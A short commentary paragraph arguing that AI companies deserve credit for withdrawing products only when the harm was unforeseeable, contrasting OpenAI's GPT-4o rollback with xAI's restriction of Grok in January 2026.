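If withdrawing a product earned too much credit, a company could release products carelessly, pull them within days and collect praise for its responsiveness each time. The credit should depend on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether it had happened before. OpenAI deserved some credit for rolling back GPT-4o and explaining why. xAI deserved much less for restricting Grok in January 2026, after two earlier failures, two rounds of promises and more than two weeks of complaints.
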